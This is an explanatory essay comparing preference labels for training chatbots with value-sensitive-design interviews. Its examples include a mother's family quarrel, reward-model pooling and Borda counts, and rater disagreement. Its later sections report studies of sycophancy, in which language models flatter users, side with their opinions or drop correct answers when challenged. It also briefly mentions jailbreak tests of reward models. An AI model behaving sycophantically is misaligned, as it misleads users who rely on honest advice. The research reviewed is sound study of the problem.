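Most of the feedback in these experiments came from a language model, and buying a television is much simpler than a family quarrel. Utility also covers only the customer, so the refusal would count as a success if the woman was still happy with it a month later, regardless of how her daughter spent her evenings. Developers could in principle also simulate the daughter's month and show it to raters, but only if they first realised that she matters.

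### Putting some context back

People who favour ratings can reply that many of these gaps are fixable faults in how developers collect labels. Developers can write guidelines that instruct raters to consider people outside the conversation, or to assume that the user might be a child. Raters can also judge a whole conversation. Anthropic's workers rated answers in conversations they had started themselves, so they at least knew what they had wanted.

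Strangers who read a conversation may also judge its answers reasonably well. In the text-and-speech experiment, readers gave the answers nearly the same average score as the original PRISM users, with a difference of less than half a point. The two groups may still have preferred different answers.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters know more about the user. They started with 3,580 requests from five datasets used to compare language models. Three models all classified 1,881 of these as needing more context. The answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, may be different for someone with high blood pressure. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions for each request, such as "Do you have hypertension?", along with possible answers. One set of answers then served as a description of the user. People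 who checked a sample of the questions considered about 76% of them important.

Human raters who saw this extra information agreed with one another about three to five percentage points more often than raters who saw only the request. The information could also change which of two models was rated higher. Raters who had it were less likely to justify their choices by style and more likely to consider whether the answer was relevant to the user.

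These improvements are useful and the change takes little effort, but the added context may not fully explain them. Raters who saw the extra information had to check each answer against every item in it before judging it, and using a checklist might increase agreement by itself. The users are also imaginary. Raters can agree about what suits a person with high blood pressure without knowing whether the person who asked has it.

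The method would help with the woman's falls, since "Do you live alone?" and "Have you fallen recently?" are obvious follow-up questions. It would be less likely to bring up her friend. Malaviya and colleagues list 18 common kinds of missing context, including the user's age, expertise and location and the length of answer they want. Apart from the intended audience, these all concern the user or the answer, not other people the answer might affect. Developers could add a question about those people, and the Envisioning Cards would be a good source of ideas.

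Interviewers, by contrast, can ask about the falls, the friend and the daughter, but the person they interview often has to imagine the technology. This can mislead them, as it may have misled the men in the plaza study. People in the PRISM survey also had to imagine instructing an AI, and someone who wrote that they wanted thorough answers might still have been irritated to hear three facts about fish. People's answers to detailed questions about an imagined situation may not accurately predict how they will react to the real one.

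Arzberger and colleagues therefore want to ask people about their values while they use a system. A researcher could let the woman read both replies, find out which one she sent, and ask her a month later whether she would send it again. The researcher could also talk to the daughter, who never saw the chatbot but might have a lot to say about it.

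## Dissent: what happens to minority and conflicting views

Suppose the daughter says the chatbot should never have helped her mother refuse. Other families would also disagree about the reply, but the company has to train one chatbot for all of them. Preference learning combines people's choices into a single score, which can hide what a reply means to a minority. Value sensitive design (VSD) has a rule that lets even a small group block a feature if its members object strongly enough.

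### Pooling labels into one score

Suppose older people who ask for help refusing a relative could get one of two replies. Reply A is a draft they can send at once. Reply B first asks whether anyone is putting pressure on them, then gives the draft. For 60% of users, the question is a small nuisance, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The other 40% have relatives who bully them, and the question may lead to help, so A is worth 0 to them and B is worth 5.

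If every user labels the pair according to their own interests, 60% pick A. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns score gaps into probabilities, fits best when A scores about 0.41 (ln(0.6/0.4)) higher than B. But the average benefit is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for A and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for B. Training therefore favours A, even though B does more good on average.

The formula assumes that everyone has the same underlying preference but sometimes misjudges it. On that assumption, the 40% who picked B actually prefer A slightly. More labels would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but would not show that the assumption was wrong.

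Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this as a problem of hidden context, which here is whether the user has a bullying relative. Their own example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but could badly hurt the students who need the money.

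Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can solve this in general using only comparisons. To see why, suppose B is worth 0.5 to the bullied users instead of 5. Everyone still makes the same choice, but A now has the higher average benefit, 0.6 against 0.2. A method trained only on the choices must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Pooling does much less harm when disagreement is noise. If hidden context shifts people's scores at random, in the same way for every reply, the learned scores rank the replies by average benefit. Raters who are equally careless about all replies would produce roughly this pattern. Pooling fails when some people have much more at stake in particular replies than others do.

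Developers could ask raters for numerical scores instead of choices. A model trained to predict those scores would learn the average if raters answer honestly and a 5 means the same to all of them. Neither condition is easy to check. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Borda count

When there are only two replies, the reward model gives the higher score to the one most people prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two, the scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that normally gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. Here, a reply's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another reply. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any reply any score,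 conditions that real training only approximates.

We can see the difference from majority rule by adding reply C, which asks about pressure and gives a helpline number but no draft. Suppose the 60% rank the replies A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
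| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. The result therefore depends on which replies the developers happen to compare. Here the extra reply helps the minority, but a different one could hurt them.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but people who supply training data for a chatbot they use might.

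A reply's Borda count can also be calculated as the average share of the other replies that each person ranks below it. It ignores how much better one reply is than the next, so moving from C to B for a user who finds both replies annoying counts as one step up the ranking, the same as moving from A to C for a user who needs the helpline.

### Why raters disagree

These examples assume that people disagree for good reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this on two collections of ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Only the combined ratings had been published, but the researchers obtained the individual ones. In MultiPref, four people compared the two answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people gave each answer in 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5.

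The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. HelpSteer2's original public release left out the examples with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it saw less dissent than the raters had expressed.

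Zhang and colleagues then classified samples of the diverging pairs by cause, with moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.59). The table lists the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
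| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from raters' mistakes. This is plausible, since people do differ about how long an answer should be. But the researchers classified the pairs themselves and did not ask the raters for their reasons. When one answer is long and the other short, a rater could reasonably prefer either, but may still have chosen carelessly. Asking the same raters again would help show how much of the disagreement is noise.

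The table also suggests that most disagreement in ordinary preference data is not moral. Someone who wants a shorter recipe is not dissenting in the way the daughter is. MultiPref includes requests from Anthropic's data on harmful behaviour, which may explain why safety and refusals appear there much more often.

### Whether models notice the disagreement

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers very different scores when raters agree on the winner and similar scores when they are split. Zhang and colleagues trained several models and found that they didn't do this. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between two answers' scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. The gap for strong disagreement was therefore closer to the gap for agreement than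 to the gap for ties. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's made the gaps smaller overall, but didn't help the models distinguish disagreement from agreement.

Developers also use language models as judges to compare chatbots, and the researchers tested how often such a judge declared a winner.

| What the human raters did | Judge picked a winner, MultiPref | Judge picked a winner, HelpSteer2 |
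|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

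This could discourage developers from building a cautious chatbot. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a test that uses real users' requests. In six of them, the request was unclear and one chatbot asked what the user meant. WildBench's judge marked down the chatbot that asked in five of these cases. Six cases is very few, but a chatbot that asks the woman what her children are afraid of might lose marks in the same way.

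The researchers recommend removing divisive requests from general tests of ability. That would stop the tests from penalising a reasonable policy just because the judge dislikes it. But if nobody examines the removed requests separately, developers will know less about how their chatbots treat people who disagree with the majority.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version the model learns an average and a spread, and in the other a probability for each of several fixed scores. A wide range is a warning that something missing from the data affects people's judgments. They encourage developers to read the replies with wide ranges and identify the missing factor.

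They tried both versions on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels, where the hidden context was which question a worker had answered. They measured how much of the variation in scores the model could attribute to the replies. With the first version, this was 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the two together. The method had detected the conflict in the combined data without information about which labels came from which question.

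To be cautious, the researchers then compared replies by a score near the bottom of each range, so that a reply some people would judge very harshly did badly even if its average was high. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1% of cases. The second version of their method reduced this to 13.4%, though it was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness (66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model). The improvement came from using the low scores, because the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of cases when the researchers compared average scores.

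Two sets of instructions are easier to tell apart than the views of many individuals. When Zhang and colleagues tested the first version on disagreement between people, it predicted raters' choices correctly only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models were correct roughly 64% to 68% of the time. The researchers' own version, which also uses ties and the strength of each preference, predicted choices about as well as the ordinary models.

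It was also slightly better at recognising disagreement. Given one pair of answers that strongly divided raters and one they agreed on, it identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Another model, which predicted how raters' scores would spread from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. Learning a range of scores therefore helps, but the model still misses a lot of disagreement. A wide range also does not show who disagrees or why, and if a model learns the range from choices alone, its scores cannot show whether B is worth 5 or 0.5 to the bullied users.

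### Value dams and flows

VSD has a simpler method, called value dams and flows, for giving weight to people who would be very unhappy with a design. Designers first remove every option to which even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object. These objections are called dams. Designers then favour the remaining options that appeal to many people, which are called flows. If a dam blocks a useful feature, the team can redesign the feature and ask people again.

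Miller, Friedman and Jancke used the method in *Value Tensions in Design* (2007), a study of a system for sharing knowledge and code in a large software company. According to Friedman and colleagues, people who asked questions and people who contributed both worried about their reputations. The team wanted to balance reputation, privacy and awareness of what colleagues were doing. They used dams and flows to decide on technical features, such as anonymous posts. They also used them to decide on company policies, such as whether contributors should get credit in their annual reviews, a change that a rater comparing two screens could not have proposed.

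The method needs a threshold for how many objectors are enough. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used about 7% to 10%, but call the right figure an open question. In the plaza survey, 22% said that the camera violated their privacy, which is above both thresholds, but only about 8% of everyone surveyed said it would still do so if a large sign announced it. If we count a privacy violation as a strong objection, a 7% threshold blocks the camera with the sign, while a 10% threshold allows it.

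The designer chooses the threshold and decides what counts as a strong objection. A designer who wants to keep the camera could set the threshold at 10% after seeing the results. Announcing it before the survey would prevent this.

The rule would probably block chatbot reply A, because bullied users have a strong reason to object to it, while the others find reply B only slightly annoying. It would do so even if only 12% of users were bullied and all of them objected. A's average benefit would then be 0.88 and B's only 0.6, so the rule would protect the minority but leave everyone else somewhat worse off. Whether that is right is a moral question that can't be settled with the survey or the threshold.

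The rule also doesn't test whether an objection is a good one. If 10% of people strongly objected to a chatbot that gives relationship advice to same-sex couples, a 10% threshold would block the feature. The team would need a prior commitment, such as equal treatment, to overrule the objectors. Dams can block features people hate, but they don't ensure that people get the features they need. For example, low-income students who want to hear about the Pell Grant might be too few to count as a flow.

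### Eleven heart patients

In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues used dams and flows with patients who had implanted heart devices. Doctors can adjust some of these devices wirelessly, and researchers had shown that an attacker could tamper with one model. A security system has to keep attackers out but give staff at an unfamiliar hospital access in an emergency. The team showed patients mock-ups of eight systems and asked which they liked and disliked. Eleven patients gave answers that the team could classify.

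| Security system | Liked it | Disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Device that staff hold against the patient's body | 3 | 0 |
| Implant that detects an emergency and allows access | 3 | 2 |
| Wristband that also calls for help and warns of magnets | 5 | 3 |
| Password tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 |
| Medical bracelet with a password on the back | 0 | 3 |
| Basic wristband | 0 | 4 |
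| Wristband with an extra function the patient chooses | 0 | 4 |
| Visible password tattoo | 1 | 6 |

If dislike counts as a strong objection, a threshold of 7% or 10% blocks every system except the device that staff hold, which only three patients liked. Denning and colleagues instead looked for a set of systems from which patients could choose. They combined that device with the wristband that calls for help and the ultraviolet tattoo. Nine of the eleven patients liked at least one of the three, and the other two liked none of the eight systems. The tattoo was unpopular overall, but the two patients who liked it liked neither of the other two systems in the set.

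Choice works well here because a patient who hates tattoos can ignore other patients' tattoos. However, Denning and colleagues warn that offering several systems could make them harder to use, and that delays in an emergency could endanger patients.

The patients' reasons were at least as useful as the totals. Security researchers had often suggested tattoos to the team, because a patient can't lose one. A Jewish patient said "a tattoo on the arm to me means a concentration camp". Another patient associated tattoos with drunks, and a third had nothing against them in principle but didn't want to present that image to other people. Some patients objected that the emergency-detecting implant would change its settings without telling them. A sound or vibration could solve that problem, but changing a tattoo's colour or shape wouldn't remove the Jewish patient's objection.

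### How interviews can lose dissent

A value dam, which rules out options that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose, can protect only people whose objections the researchers hear. If 5% of the population holds a view, a random sample of 11 people has a 57% chance of including nobody who holds it. With 120 people, as in the plaza interviews, the chance falls to 0.2%, but for a view held by 1% it is still 30%. None of the patients disliked the device that staff hold, yet even if almost a quarter of all patients disliked it, a random sample of 11 would include no objectors 5% of the time. The patients also came from a single clinic in Boston.

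Preference datasets are much larger than sets of interviews, but a few people can supply many of the labels. About 20 workers supplied most of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, so a view held by 5% of the public could easily have been missing there too. Even if a dissenter took part, their label would look the same as a mistake when each comparison had only one rater.

Some people keep quiet even when researchers invite them to speak. Friedman and colleagues give the example of assembly-line workers, who may have little control over a system that affects them, and advise designers to let such people contribute with as little risk as possible. A private interview is safer than a workshop with the boss in the room. The young man who wanted to record police officers harassing him expressed this wish in a written story, and might not have mentioned it in front of an officer. Raters face less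 of this pressure because they usually work alone and don't have to defend a choice to someone more powerful, but they may still choose what they think the company wants.

Researchers also decide which answers to analyse and report. Denning and colleagues conducted 17 interviews and excluded four, two because they were incomplete and two because of an irregularity in the questions. The team couldn't classify the answers that two of the remaining 13 patients gave to the comparison. They also recorded a patient who both liked and disliked a system as "neither", which makes mixed feelings look the same as no feelings.

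There is no sign that the researchers hid inconvenient opinions. Some of them had helped develop the wristband system, yet they reported that nobody liked the basic version and four patients disliked it. But each person was 9% of the sample, so the six missing patients could have changed which systems a strict threshold would allow.

### Noise, taste and principled objections

To respond well to disagreement, a developer needs to know what kind it is. If a rater would choose differently on another day for no particular reason, the disagreement is noise, and the developer can average it out. If she wants a short reply but doesn't mind other people getting a long one, the disagreement is a matter of taste, and a setting could satisfy everybody. If she thinks the chatbot shouldn't give a particular reply to anyone, she has a principled objection, and letting her turn off that reply for herself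 doesn't resolve the objection.

| Kind of disagreement | What preference labels need | What interviews need |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Several raters per pair, and some pairs shown to the same rater twice | A second conversation on another day |
| Taste | An identifier for each rater, and many choices by the same person | A question about whether other people may have the option |
| Principled objection | The same question about other people, and a written reason | Follow-up questions about when the objection applies |

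Labels are better than interviews for measuring noise, because comparisons are easier to repeat. VSD researchers often use second coders, but this shows only whether two researchers interpret an answer the same way, not whether the interviewee would give the same answer again.

Interviews are better than rater comparisons at separating taste from principle. One person who doesn't want a chatbot to sound human may only want to turn this off for themselves, while another may think that it deceives people and that nobody should have it. Both would reject the same replies when comparing them. An interviewer can tell the two views apart by asking whether it would be all right for the chatbot to talk that way to someone who had requested it.

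Developers could also ask raters that question, at least about the pairs on which they disagree. The daughter might say that she just wanted a kinder message to her, which a better draft could provide. Or she might say that a chatbot should never help anyone turn down a family's offer of care without hearing from the family first. Her mother would probably object to that rule just as strongly.

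## Why stated values and choices can differ

People's choices can also conflict with the values they state. Suppose the mother says in an interview that her chatbot should tell her frankly when she is being unfair to her children. A week later she complains to it about her daughter and gets two replies to choose from. She picks the one that praises her patience over the one that suggests she was too sharp with somebody who is frightened for her. A developer with both records has to decide which of them, if either, shows what she values.

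### What a choice reveals

Until the 1980s, most economists would have trusted people's choices over their stated values. Revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, is used to infer what people prefer from what they choose. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, anyone who picks X from a set that also contains Y is taken to consider X at least as good as Y. This works only if people choose consistently. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks X when Y is available does not later pick Y and reject X when both are available again.

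Reasonable people sometimes break this rule. The encyclopedia's example is a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket, but would take the apple if there were also an orange. She likes apples as much in both cases, but taking the last piece of fruit is rude. Similarly, a rater might prefer the camera trial to the refusal when these are the only two replies, but switch to the refusal after seeing a third reply that mocks the children, because the refusal looks gentle by comparison.

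According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, economists once generally assumed that people can rank every pair of outcomes, that their rankings are consistent and don't depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and that their choices reveal these rankings. They also treated the rankings as a measure of each person's welfare. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, question that last assumption. They distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's true interests. The two coincide when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But at four companies where new employees had to sign up for a retirement savings plan, only 25% to 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. Employees' views about saving can't explain most of that difference.

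Raters' choices only partly meet the conditions for revealing what they value. Raters choose actively, so defaults don't distort their choices. But while a shopper who buys uncomfortable shoes feels the discomfort, a rater neither suffers from bad advice nor learns how it turned out for the person who followed it. Beshears and colleagues treat limited personal experience as a warning sign because people learn what is good for them from feedback. Raters also usually have to pick one of the answers the model wrote, while a shopper can leave without buying anything. Unlike shoppers, raters work from guidelines, so their choices can reveal the company's priorities instead of their own.

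The mother has a stake in the reply, so her own choice is better evidence than a stranger's label. But Beshears and colleagues also warn about choices influenced by marketing, and a reply that praises her patience may influence her in much the same way.

### Preferences formed during the asking

A person may not have a settled preference before being asked. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested 261 male undergraduates with pairs of bets. One bet in each pair was more likely to win, and the other had a bigger prize. The students chose the bet they preferred from each pair, then later priced each bet separately. Students who had chosen the bet that was more likely to win often put a higher price on the other one.

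Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had done this. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 in 36 of losing 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and 1 in 36 of losing 100. The average returns are about 385 points for A and 386 for B. He chose B all three times, but he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 each time for B. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

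He gave the same verdict every time under each method, so his answers weren't careless, and repeating either question alone would have suggested a firm preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversal by how people approach the two tasks. People naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the prize has a large influence, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

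These reversals violate procedure invariance, which *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* describes as the principle that preferences don't change with how they are measured. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* treats a reversal as a clear bias, since one option can't be both better and worse than another by the same standard. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought reversals were not necessarily irrational. Either way, a researcher who uses only one of the methods won't notice a reversal.

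Some theorists conclude that people construct their overall preferences when someone asks for them. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that "reasons do not come with previously assigned weights", and that people assign the weights while deciding. If so, a weight estimated from raters' choices, such as the 0.49 for independence in the bank example, depends partly on the task they were given. Raters might weigh independence differently if they scored one reply at a time or answered an interviewer's questions.

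The mother's two answers may differ because the interviewer's question made her think about what a good adviser is like, while the comparison made her react to two specific replies, one of which hurt to read.

### Agreeable answers

Another explanation is that she chose the more pleasant reply against her better judgment. If many raters did this, they could teach a model sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the helpfulness labels from Anthropic's dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. The largest effects were only about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors.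 Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Anthropic's workers rated answers to messages they had written themselves, so an answer that agreed with the user usually agreed with the rater.

Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare two replies to a user who held a mistaken belief. One reply corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed convincingly. Five crowdworkers compared the replies for each of the 266 mistaken beliefs. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

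This second result doesn't show that people choose flattery over their own values. The crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else, so they had no reason to feel flattered, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. They could have cared a great deal about truth and still been fooled. The researchers also made the task difficult by selecting each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts. Giving raters time and sources would address this kind of error but wouldn't help if they enjoyed agreement.

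Later work has made the link between raters and sycophancy look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred answers in three datasets, including Anthropic's, were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so raters were not wrong to prefer the more validating answer in those cases.

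*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and the third measures how far it validates users or avoids challenging them when they ask for advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

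| Test | Model | After learning to predict text | After training on sample answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed facts | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Disputed facts | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Disputed facts | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
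| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. On opinions and personal advice, most of the increase came earlier, when the models learned from sample answers. Sharma and colleagues had similarly noted that Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, already showed some sycophancy when its reinforcement learning began. A sycophantic chatbot is therefore poor evidence that raters chose flattery. But raters may still have contributed, because labels that strongly favoured frankness should have reduced sycophancy more.

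The finding closest to the mother's case is that people can both prefer and trust sycophantic advice about personal relationships (Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization*). Someone who trusts the advice may still defend her choice on reflection, so asking her to think again won't necessarily lead her back to preferring frank advice.

### Looking good

The mother's answer to the interviewer may be no more reliable. People tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Wanting frank criticism sounds more admirable than wanting praise, and she was speaking to a stranger who would write down her answer.

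In the plaza study, interviews and questionnaires produced much the same verdicts. This is only a limited check on the problem, because few people would be embarrassed to admit that they don't mind a camera. They might be less open about wanting flattery or resenting their children.

Raters can also adjust their answers for an audience. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their judgments when they believe these will train a system. Some override their own judgment to teach the system norms they consider desirable. They may want to look good, or sincerely believe that a system used by many people should meet a higher standard. A rater who enjoys praise could mark it down because she doesn't want chatbots to praise everyone. Her behaviour as a user would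 then be a better guide to her taste than her label, which would reflect a principle.

### Same values, different choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether researchers can change people's choices without changing what they value. They used a driving game on a grid, in which each move costs one point, a coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants learned these scores, then compared short clips of a vehicle driving around the grid.

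People can use the same scores to judge a clip by the points earned in it or by how its decisions affect the whole journey. Suppose the destination is several squares to the east and a coin is one square to the north. In one clip the vehicle collects the coin and then drives two squares east, for a total of −2. In the other it drives three squares east, for a total of −3. The first clip is better if you count only the points earned in it. But the detour adds two moves to the journey and the coin offsets only one of them, so the second clip shows the better decision.

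In three main studies, the researchers tried to move people towards one way of judging or the other. In the first, they displayed either the points earned in each clip or a figure for how far the driving fell short of the best possible, without telling people to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these figures. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table also includes a follow-up to the second study.

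| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards points earned | Shift towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game, then used another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

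The results for good decisions may be weaker partly because people in the control groups already tended to judge that way, which left little room for change. The researchers also think that calculating the quality of a decision tired people out. In another follow-up, they added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. They reused the question about decision-making and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question had a significant effect in the intended direction, but the new one significantly shifted people towards the way of judging that the decision-making question was meant to encourage. Wording can therefore affect how people judge, but it isn't a reliable way to control it.

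These studies are small and use a game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most chatbot training involves single answers, for which the two ways of judging largely coincide. Still, the results show that people who know and accept the same scores can make different choices because of a display, a lesson or the wording of a question. The mother might choose differently if the chatbot asked "Which reply is better advice?" instead of "Which reply do you prefer?", though nobody has tested this.

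The researchers present their method as a way to improve training, and in most of the studies it helped a model learn the game's real scores. They could check this because they had set the scores themselves. A family quarrel has no such scores, and a company that trained its raters to judge replies in a particular way might get more consistent labels without learning more about what people value.

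### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared behaviour with stated preferences outside the laboratory. Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting what users would do, such as reply to a tweet or linger on it. In February 2023 the researchers collected the first ten tweets that this algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

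Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the ratings vary). But they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the recent political ones, by 0.18, and the algorithm's choices were also much angrier, by 0.75. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The algorithm was therefore a success judged by users' behaviour, but not judged by what they said about political tweets.

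The researchers then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what that user had said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. It fell greatly when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, and users' exposure to their own side didn't increase. Users' statements therefore didn't provide a complete ranking policy, and the researchers had to add a social aim of their own.

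A rater who carefully compares two answers is more like these survey respondents than like someone scrolling through Twitter. The audit therefore gives more reason to avoid training chatbots on how long people chat or how often they return than to avoid training them on preference labels. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when sycophantic models increase engagement. The small overall difference in the audit also hid an opposite result for political tweets, so a developer who averages over all conversations could miss a conflict that appears mainly in family advice.

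The comparison has limits. Unlike a chatbot, which writes a new answer for each user, a Twitter feed selects from what other people have written. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and only about 20 tweets per person were available to re-rank.

### Whether to trust the choice or the statement

A developer could accept that the mother prefers praise. The best argument for this is that people know things about themselves that they can't put into words, and nobody else is clearly better placed to overrule them. The main alternative is to ask about the preferences she would have with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Philosophers call these her ideally considered preferences, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no easy way to determine them. A developer who claims to know them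 may be substituting their own. The argument for accepting people's choices is strong when they choose repeatedly for themselves and live with the results, and much weaker for paid raters, who do neither.

The best argument for trusting reflective statements is that choices can conflict with one another. Beshears and colleagues give an example in which a person gives up 4 to gain 6 one period later, and counts anything in the future at half its value. Well in advance, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so the plan is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person intends to go ahead. When the time comes, the loss is immediate and the plan is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so the person always backs out.

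Frank advice may be like this, because it hurts now and helps later. If the chatbot asked the mother on Monday how to treat her on Friday, she would choose frankness, but on Friday she would choose praise. Both are choices, so a rule of trusting choices can't decide between them. The immediate sting at least doesn't distort what she says on reflection. But Beshears and colleagues conclude only that deciding between an earlier plan and a later choice requires a further assumption about what is good for the person, not that the earlier plan is always right. The mother may want comfort on Friday for a good reason she didn't foresee on Monday.

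Finally, a developer can try to find out what caused the conflict, as Lichtenstein did when she asked the student about his bids. The best argument for this approach is that different causes call for different remedies. The mother might explain that she wants frankness in general but had just come off an upsetting phone call, in which case the chatbot could ask whether she wants advice or sympathy. If she says that the frank reply was rude, the developer should change its tone. She might also admit that she asked for frankness because it seemed the right thing to say, in which case her choice is the better guide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly suggest collecting preferences in more than one way. For example, asking people to judge outcomes can show that they prefer winning a lottery to losing it, and asking them to judge decisions can show that they think buying a ticket is a mistake.

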